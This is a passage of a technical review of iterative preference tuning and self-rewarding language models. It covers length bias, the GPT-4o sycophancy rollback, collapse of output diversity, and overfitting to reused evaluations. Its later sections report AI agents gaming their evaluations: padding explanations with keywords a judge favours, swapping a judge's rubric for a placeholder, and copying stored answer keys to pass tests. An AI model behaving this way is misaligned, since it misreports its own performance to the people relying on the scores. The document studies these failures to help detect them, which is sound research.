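Here $\Delta$ is the margin from ordinary DPO, which measures the shift towards the chosen answer, and the bars denote length in tokens. At the start of a round $\Delta$ is zero, so only the lengths matter. With $\alpha = 0.02$, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one puts 2 inside the brackets, so the loss is already low and the pair pushes the policy only weakly. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the term is −2, and the pair initially pushes the policy about seven times as hard.

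Liu and colleagues applied the penalty from the second round onwards, because the first had brought answers to roughly GPT-4's length. Average length then stayed close to 2,000 characters, while the length-corrected win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%. But accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. They reported no maths results for the policy without the penalty, so the drop could be due to the penalty or the repeated training.

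Later results with length penalties were less encouraging. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested two of them over four rounds. In its tests, a penalty in the loss cut the average length only from 1,709 to 1,613. Deducting points for length when labelling the pairs also had a limited effect, and it made the policy worse.

Iterative training could still produce long answers in 2026. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compared iterative methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. After three rounds, average length ranged from 1,948 to 3,249 characters, depending on the method and the judge. The policy with the longest answers had a length-corrected win rate of only 39.0%.

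Their own method uses a judge that compares answers along three learned dimensions and puts the scores for each on the same scale. During training, the method monitors how much of the variation in scores comes from each dimension. If one starts to dominate, it reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. The resulting policy's answers averaged 1,600 characters and won 56.5% of length-corrected comparisons. Training also limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have helped keep them short.

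Suppressing one habit can encourage another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds per setting. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty probably discouraged hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers.

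A multiple-choice accuracy test did not detect the damage. Lamparth and colleagues proved more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Developers have to tune a policy with the corrected judge and look for changes in other features of its answers, such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. In repeated training, each correction could therefore leave a new habit for the next round to correct.

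### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

Sycophancy is unwarranted flattery or agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The new reward from users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

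A modest change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer gains one point from user ratings and loses half a point on the primary reward. With weights of 20% on user ratings and 80% on the primary reward, flattery loses 0.2 points overall. With weights of 40% and 60%, it gains 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first set of weights makes the odds of flattery about seven times lower, and the second makes them nearly three times higher.

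OpenAI's checks had other gaps besides the lack of a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The trial with real users, like the new reward, measured whether users liked the answers, so it probably had the same weakness. Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but OpenAI chose to trust the positive results over their doubts.

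Other research also suggests that people reward this behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 study in *Science*, by Cheng and colleagues, in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Validating advice made participants less willing to repair their conflicts with others, but they rated the validating assistants more highly.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI traces the problem to a single update, so the episode is better evidence of over-optimisation against a changed reward than of drift. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year but doesn't report whether sycophancy had been rising across them. The episode does resemble drift in that small changes can each pass their own test and add up to a large one.

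OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch. Those tests would not have caught the goblins, because nobody had thought to look for them.

### Loss of diversity

Ordinary preference tuning makes less favored answers rarer even in a single round. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) notes that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model gives each equally often. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives A 98% of the time. A much stronger penalty, $\beta = 1$, would hold A to 60% in one round, but five rounds with a moving reference would take it to 88%.

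Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this process ends. In their model, a generator produces $K$ samples, a user picks one according to the Bradley-Terry rule, and the next generator learns the distribution of the picks perfectly. When $K$ is large, each round has the same effect as ideal tuning with $\beta = 1$ and a reference that moves every round. Let $r$ be the fixed score behind the users' choices and $p_t$ the current distribution. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least

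$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\max}}}.$$

Improvement therefore continues as long as the scores vary. Since the scores have a maximum, the variation must eventually vanish. The generator ends up producing only top-scoring samples, in the same proportions relative to each other as at the start.

If recipes in cups and recipes in grams score exactly the same, this theory predicts that neither will displace the other. One can take over only if it has a slight advantage or by chance. Rare answers are especially likely to be lost by chance. A kind of answer that makes up 0.1% of the policy's output has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 random samples, and a policy that learned only from those samples would never produce it again.

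Ferbach and colleagues also showed that selecting outputs with a judge can change features the judge doesn't score. They trained an image generator on ten classes of object, such as aeroplanes, and selected images that a classifier labelled confidently, whatever the class. Over ten rounds, the mix of classes became increasingly uneven, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

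Mixing in original data kept the classes roughly even, and the average score still rose before levelling off. The theory bounds how far the generator can move if selected samples make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. If $K = 4$ and selected samples make up a fifth of the data, the KL divergence from the original cannot exceed 1.39 nats.

The same remedy would limit the habit whose odds double each round. If half of every round's training answers came from the original model, the habit would settle at about 7% of answers instead of spreading to nearly all of them. With 80% original answers, it would settle at 1.3%. The remedy would also limit how far good changes spread.

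Competing preferences can also preserve variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a loop that picks one of two scores at random for each selection. They proved that both kinds of favoured answer survive if the two scores favour clearly different answers, all other answers become less common in each round, and the loop uses each score often enough.

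In their image experiment, the generator produced essentially one class when the loop used a single preference. With two equally frequent preferences, the output was as varied as if it had three evenly represented classes, and with five preferences, as if it had more than five. But when the loop used one preference 30% of the time and the other 70%, the output again collapsed to about one class, so a minority preference can disappear even when it is used that often.

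In language models, much of the loss of diversity can happen before any judge compares the policy's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through successive stages of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the original model's diversity.

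| Model | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think model lost the most diversity when it learned from examples written by just two other models. The Instruct model started from that narrowed version, and fine-tuning on examples from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity. The source of the training answers can therefore matter more than the tuning method, and some of the loss is reversible.

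Some of the decline is also desirable, because a better model gives fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the decline remained on a test of instruction-following, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

Losing correct alternatives can limit later rounds. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that repeated training raised accuracy on a single try, but that the first model could already solve nearly all the newly solved problems if it had enough tries. Later rounds mostly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already produce, and that kind of progress depends on those answers being varied.

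In creative writing, quality can rise while variety falls. A language-model judge preferred the tuned Olmo models' stories to the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the variety among 16 stories written for the same prompt fell from the equivalent of 6.9 entirely different stories to 2.6.

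## Models that judge their own answers

If one model both writes and scores the answers, training might improve both skills together. Scoring an answer is an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions could also become a better judge. It would then label the next round's answers more accurately, which should produce a better policy. A frozen judge can't improve, and retraining a separate judge usually takes new labels from people or another model.

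Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at Meta in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They hoped it would eventually let models improve beyond the level of the people who label their answers.

### Self-rewarding training

The team fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on two small sets of examples. The first contained 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset. The second contained 1,630 examples of judging, each with a question, an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote the justifications and scores, and the team kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had, so human preferences shaped the judge from the start.

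Each round then had four steps:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The current policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy scores every answer three times, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a pair for DPO, unless their scores are equal.

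Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning on human data, so the policy judged its own answers in only two. The team also relied in a small way on an outside model, Claude 2, which compared saved versions so they could decide when to stop training.

| | After fine-tuning on human data | After one self-judged round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
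| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

A third self-judged round raised the win rate to 23.0%, half the previous round's gain, and Yuan and colleagues expected progress to level off. These win rates were not corrected for length, so some of the improvement may reflect the longer answers. The researchers also favoured the later versions more strongly in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

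The evidence that judging improved is weaker. Before the model saw any judging examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on those examples added 13.6 points, while the two self-judged rounds together added 3.0. The test set had only 541 examples, so gains of one or two points could be due to chance. The wording of the scoring instructions made a far larger difference. With another published prompt, the model's agreement before judge training was only 26.6%, presumably because it gave many answers equal scores.

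### Adding a judge of judgments

Self-rewarding training uses only pairs of answers, not pairs of judgments, so it doesn't directly reward better judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added a third role for the same model, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's judgments of the same answer.

Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. The team picked the answer whose scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, and the team ranked them by their wins, much as chess ratings rank players. The best and worst judgments formed a DPO pair to train the model's judging, alongside the usual pairs of answers.

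The judge favoured long answers, so the team also had to stop answers from getting longer each round. For each prompt, it chose the shortest answer with a score near the top of the range and rejected the longest answer with a score near the bottom. If the scores run from 3 to 5, the setting of 0.4 used in the last round means that the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most 3.8. The meta-judge favoured long judgments too, so the team discarded pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

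After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding training with the same kind of length control reached 35.5%. Wu and colleagues credit the difference to the meta-judge, but the timing makes this uncertain. They trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds, yet the lead grew from 0.6 points after round three to 4.0 after round four.

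The judge also remained inaccurate. After four rounds, it agreed with GPT-4 on 57% of 170 pairs of ordinary answers, compared with 50% for guessing. When the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with its choice 64.5% of the time. The version without a meta-judge did just as well by the fourth round, although it had been less accurate in earlier rounds.

The meta-judge soon developed a bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. As a result, the judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Adding a third role gives the model more training data, but no outside information that could correct such a bias.

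### When the chosen and rejected answers grow alike

In self-rewarding training, the rejected answers improve along with the chosen ones because both come from the latest policy. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters for four rounds and used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge to score its answers. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores shrank ninefold over those rounds.

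This weakens the training signal. For one pair, the DPO update is proportional to

$$\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the margin by which the policy has already shifted towards the chosen answer. At the start of a round $\hat r$ is zero, so the first factor is one half. The second factor is the change in weights that would make the chosen answer more likely, minus the change that would do the same for the rejected one. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, these changes almost cancel. Wang and colleagues proved that the second factor is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. A noisy judge also mislabels more pairs as the answers get closer in quality.

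Their remedy draws on the original model for rejected answers and on a preview of the next model for chosen ones. The original and current models each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores them all. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen answer, and the worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers. If its best answer scores higher than the current model's, that answer replaces it as the chosen one. The current model then trains on the resulting pairs.

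Two rounds of this method use about as much computing as four ordinary rounds. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. After correction for length, the rates were 27.9% and 19.9%. Four rounds with the old rejected answers alone reached 29.1% before the correction, so most of the benefit came from those answers. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the whole method raised the win rate only from 32.9% to 33.7%.

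Old answers restore the contrast, but they differ from new ones in style as well as quality. If the policy has come to favour a phrase since the first round, that phrase will tend to appear only in the chosen answers, and DPO will reinforce it.

### Two scorers in one model

A model trained with DPO can score answers in two ways. One can prompt it to judge an answer, or compute the answer's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, which measures how far training has raised the answer's probability. If self-rewarding training worked as intended, the two scores should mostly agree.

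Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the internal reward models of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as expected by chance. On new answers, disagreement rose slightly, from 49.5% after the first round to 52.5% after the third. The model's prompted judge was right only about half the time on a standard test of reward models.

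Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss when the two scorers disagree and at least one is confident, and it restricts DPO to pairs on which they agree. Over three rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding with a prompted judge ended at 10.7%, and training on labels from a strong outside reward model reached 15.9%. The method also used several judging prompts and a length correction, so consistency doesn't explain the whole lead. When the team left out the penalty in the last round, the win rate was still 22.7%.

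Agreement between the two scorers is useful when they make different mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and are still right only 70% of the time. On the reward-model test, Zhou and colleagues found that labels on which the scorers agreed were more accurate than either scorer alone, so at least some of their errors differed. But training the scorers to agree could make their errors more alike, which would make agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct.

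### A proof of convergence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theoretical explanation for the gains. They prove a bound on the final error in which the term for the starting model's quality shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. In their analysis, the model doesn't score answers out of five. The reward is the log-probability that the current policy gives to an answer,

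$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x).$$

Each round uses the current policy as its reference, so with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Answers that the policy already favours become more likely, and the rest become rarer.

Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the policy's most likely answer to a prompt. The policy condition number is the average, over prompts, of one divided by that answer's probability:

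$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If the favourite answer always has a probability of one half, $\kappa$ is 2. If the favourite answer is 100 tokens long and the policy gives each of those tokens a probability of 90%, $\kappa$ is about 38,000. When $\kappa$ is high, the policy spreads its probability over many answers, so a limited sample shows little about which one is the favourite.

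A single round can therefore fail. Fu and colleagues count a failure on a prompt if the new policy gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. In the hardest cases, any algorithm that learns from $n$ samples fails on a share of prompts of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from. When $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, one round can't reliably produce a confident policy.

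Repeated rounds help because the condition number contracts. Each round shrinks its distance from some stable level $U$ by at least a constant factor $q<1$:

$$\kappa_T\le U+q^T(\kappa_0-U).$$

For example, if $U=2$, $q=1/11$ and $\kappa_0=100$, the limit on $\kappa$ falls to 10.9 after one round, 2.8 after two and 2.1 after three. With $n$ samples per round, $q$ is roughly $1/(1+\sqrt{nc})$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round.

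The main theorem uses this to limit how often the final policy gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that share of prompts is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The second term in the brackets contains $\kappa_0$ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

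The exponential decay can at most halve the bound. Because $c$ covers every round, including the starting policy, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the second term, the one that decays, is never larger than the first. The first term doesn't shrink with more rounds, and it also depends on the starting policy through $c$.

### When the favourite answer is wrong

A larger limitation is that the theorem concerns only the policy's confidence in its own favourite answer. The bound doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct or whether people would like it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit an outside preference. They describe a second stage of efficient learning after the policy has stabilised, but their bound for that stage is still on the policy's confidence in its own favourite answer.

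Consider a question with two possible answers, where the policy gives the wrong one 60% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the ideal update squares the odds in every round:

| Round | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 1.04 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.00 |

The condition number approaches its ideal value of 1 while accuracy falls almost to zero. The condition number would fall in exactly the same way if the 60% answer were correct, but accuracy would rise to 99.8%. A weaker penalty only speeds this up. At $\beta=0.1$, a single round raises the most probable answer from 60% to 98.9%.

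The theorem also describes a different system from the one Yuan and colleagues built. A reward based on log-probability always ranks the policy's most probable answer first, but a judge with a scoring prompt can give its highest score to an answer that the policy rarely produces. This can correct the policy's mistakes or add new ones. The proof therefore can't explain gains that depend on the judge using information that the policy doesn't use when it answers.

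Majority voting, a common way to train without labels, has the same weakness. The model answers a question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. In the example, the majority of 15 samples is wrong 79% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples is wrong 98% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this systematic error from the chance error of a small sample. More samples reduce the chance error, but without outside supervision there is generally no way to tell that the model's most common answer is wrong. The paper's method therefore addresses only the chance error, by making cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

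### How many rounds help

The number of useful rounds has varied across experiments since 2024. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for self-rewarding training with a prompted judge. The experiments used different data and evaluators, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Policy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (Zhou and colleagues) | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% | |
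| Mistral 7B Instruct (Zhou and colleagues) | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Wang and colleagues, 2025) | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3 8B with length control (Wu and colleagues) | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |

Both Mistral policies did best after one round. The Instruct version's uncorrected win rate rose throughout, from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers nearly doubled in length, so a team without the correction would have seen steady progress. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a late decline in another Llama 3 policy, whose corrected win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8% and then fell to 16.9%. That policy's training reused the same prompts each round, which may have contributed to the decline.

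Mistral's weak judge is a plausible reason for its early peak. The Llama 3.1 policy had learned to judge by training on scores and explanations that GPT-4o helped produce, so its labels may have been better from the start.

Long training on a model's own signals usually ends up reducing its accuracy on reasoning problems, where accuracy is easy to check. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared rewards based on majority votes with rewards based on the model's confidence. Every method improved accuracy at first and later reduced it. The timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness, and less on how the method was tuned. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), held-out accuracy collapsed just as the reward for agreeing with the majority jumped. But He, Zuo and colleagues found that training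 on very small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when every initial majority was wrong. They did not study prompted self-judging, so their results apply only indirectly to the systems in the table.

### What an outside check changes

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether the model's wrong labels cause the collapse. One run trained on majority votes, another on true labels, and a third on majority votes with the wrong ones removed. Accuracy in the first run rose briefly and then fell sharply, after the votes had become steadily less accurate. Removing the wrong votes kept training stable. The third run used true labels only to find and discard wrong votes, not to replace them with correct answers.

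A partial check can also help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to votes that an external tool supports, which can overturn a false majority. False majorities were much more common on harder problems, where a model without labels most needs help.

For open-ended answers, replacing the model's own judgments with an outside judge's doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated their experiments with Auto-J, a separate judge model. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. Wu and colleagues got a corrected win rate of 24.6% after one round with a 34-billion-parameter outside reward model, compared with 27.9% with the model's own judgments. They suspected that the outside model favoured long answers. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters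 learned nearly as much from its own judgments as from those of models with 7 to 30 billion.

The check can come from the model itself. He and colleagues also had models verify their own answers to problems that are easier to check than to solve, such as an equation whose solution can be tested by substituting it back in. In these early tests, accuracy kept improving without the later collapse. The policy still judged itself, but the result of each check depended on the problem, not on how often the policy gave that answer.

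## Over-fitting to an evaluation that is reused

Developers also optimise against a fixed test. They change the training data, the learning rate or the judge's instructions, train again, and keep the change if the test score rises. They never use the score as a reward, but it determines which policy they keep.

Choosing the best of 20 training recipes by their scores on a fixed test is best-of-n selection applied to recipes, with the test as the frozen judge. If the test overrates long answers, recipes that produce long answers will tend to win, as happens with over-optimisation within a training run. Some recipes will also score well by luck, because any limited set of questions happens to suit some policies better than others.

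### How lucky the best score is

Suppose a team trains 20 equally good policies, each of which would answer half of all possible questions correctly. The team tests each on 200 questions. Chance gives every score a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}} = 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best policy scores about 56.6%. Its 6.6-point lead disappears on new questions.

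The table gives the average size of this false lead, in points.

| Equally good policies tested | 200 questions | 2,000 questions | 20,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Using ten times as many questions shrinks the lead about as much as testing five policies instead of 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the policies' scores are independent. Policies from the same team usually make many of the same mistakes, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the lead of the best of 20 falls by half, to 3.3 points.

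When the policies differ in true quality, the top scorer is still the best choice. If true quality varies as much as luck does, on average half of the winner's lead is real. The team is mistaken only if it expects the winner to score as high on a new evaluation.

### Why it matters that each choice depends on the last result

The table's figures also apply only if the team chose all its policies before seeing any scores. In practice, each result influences what the team tries next, which can make the false lead much larger.

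If 101 policies answer 200 yes-or-no questions at random, the best of them will score about 59%. A team could get a higher score by reversing all the answers of every policy that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote of the 101. After the reversals, the policies average 52.8% on this test, and the vote combines their small advantages. The vote scores about 71% on the test, although the team saw only scores and never the correct answers. On new questions, it scores 50%. Few teams would do this on purpose, but a team that keeps every small change that raised the score and drops every change that lowered it is doing something similar.

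Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a way to limit this damage in 2015, in work on what statisticians call adaptive data analysis. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state a version of the result. If the test results can lead to at most $M$ different final models, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the test score of every one of those models is within

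$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score, where $n$ is the number of test questions.

Suppose a team tests 50 models on the same 5,000 questions, with $\delta = 0.05$. If the team fixes all 50 models in advance, $M$ is 50 and the bound is 2.8 points. If it sees each model's exact score before choosing the next, there are 5,001 possible scores at each step. $M$ can then be as large as $5{,}001^{50}$, and the bound rises to 21 points. These are worst-case guarantees, so the actual error is usually much smaller.

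A guarded holdout lowers $M$ by revealing less to the developer. Bertran and colleagues adapted the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine learning competitions. After each attempt, the developer learns only whether the new model beat the best one so far, and the process stops after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 attempts. The bound for the seventh improvement is 4.7 points.

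### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Severe over-fitting to a reused evaluation seems to be rare. Bertran and colleagues review a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for years. Models scored noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. If over-fitting had been the main cause of the drop, many of those improvements should have vanished. In another 2019 study, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial over-fitting.

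Researchers have proposed several reasons. Competing models make similar predictions, which reduces the number of truly different attempts. Tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes-or-no questions. Bertran and colleagues add that successful training recipes are short. A researcher may see hundreds of scores but keeps only a handful of familiar choices, such as an optimiser and a batch size, and a short description can't contain much detail about particular test questions.

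One experiment studied this kind of over-fitting with agents running on Claude Opus. An "explorer" agent made up to several hundred attempts to improve a model while watching its validation score. Another agent compressed the winning recipe into at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce it without access to the validation data. Across eight tasks, the fresh agent came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 recipes. The explorer's scores on held-out data also rose along with its validation scores. Explorers that learned only whether each attempt was an improvement did as well as those that saw exact scores.

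Bertran and colleagues induced over-fitting by giving explorers the validation examples, telling them to maximise the score "at all costs", and making some of the tests easier to memorise. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents given 128-token descriptions could not reproduce any of these 38, and also failed on six of the other 64. Reproduction from a short description can therefore test for over-fitting, at least when the over-fitting is this blatant.

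Inconsistent testing can look like over-fitting from reuse. Earlier research agents had performed worse the longer they searched, and their developers blamed over-fitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this decline in *AIRA2*, using 30 Kaggle competitions. Their agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, so a lucky split or a bug in the scoring code could make a poor solution look excellent. The team then kept the splits constant, hid the answers from the agents and scored every solution externally. After 72 hours, the agents' average percentile rank against human competitors was 76.0, compared with 56.3 without these changes.

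Hambardzumyan and colleagues reserved a separate set for choosing the final solution, but choosing on the set used to guide the search worked almost as well. The agents had been favouring solutions that scored well by chance, rather than memorising a fixed test. The team warns that memorisation could still become a problem with more computing power.

This evidence is more reassuring about scores that improve by luck than about a biased judge. Image benchmarks have thousands of items with recorded answers, whereas tests of helpfulness or honesty often have a few hundred prompts and may use a language model to score the responses. One of Bertran and colleagues' eight tasks, training a reward model on Anthropic's preference data, also showed no over-fitting. But that test measured agreement with further labels of the same kind, so it could not show whether the labels were right.

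### A judge tuned on 15 cases

Developers often tune a judge on very few cases because human labels are expensive. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report from September 2026, Vansh Wahi describes a judge that rated directories of code from 1 to 5. After each test, a language model rewrote the judge's instructions. Tuning brought exact agreement with senior engineers to 80% on 15 directories, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 with the same instructions.

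Over-fitting probably explains only part of that drop. Even if nobody had tuned the instructions, agreement on 12 of 15 cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. The engineers also scored only those 15 directories, and a language model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39 (41%), and some of the mismatches may be the labelling model's mistakes.

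The 51.9% agreement may be slightly too high, because it was the best result from six versions Wahi tried on the same 54 directories. Four rewrites of the scoring criteria left agreement at 43% to 46%. Making the judge give its reasons before its score then raised the number of matches from 23 to 28 of 54.

In another of Wahi's systems, an optimiser rewrote the instructions of an agent that reviewed legal documents. The judge that scored the agent's explanations rewarded certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a set passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses. Testing the agent on new documents would not expose this trick, because the judge would reward the same keywords. To detect it, a developer would need a different judge or a direct count of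 the faults the agent found.

An optimiser can also exploit weaknesses in the software around a judge. In an early prototype, one replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software silently recorded a 3 each time. Because human scores tended to be near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

Wahi's agents also found stored answer keys in their workspace and passed all 47 cases of a contract test. Without file access, the same agent passed 68.1%. A mistake in the test revealed the copying, because one case had a reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants such cases and treats a perfect score as a sign of a leak.

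Wahi also freezes part of each larger test as a holdout that the optimiser never sees. On the largest test, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimiser could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though he considers the result good evidence that the improvement generalised.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents can now try hundreds of alignment methods in two days, which makes the reuse of evaluations a more urgent problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a large test of such agents, carried out through an Anthropic research programme. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

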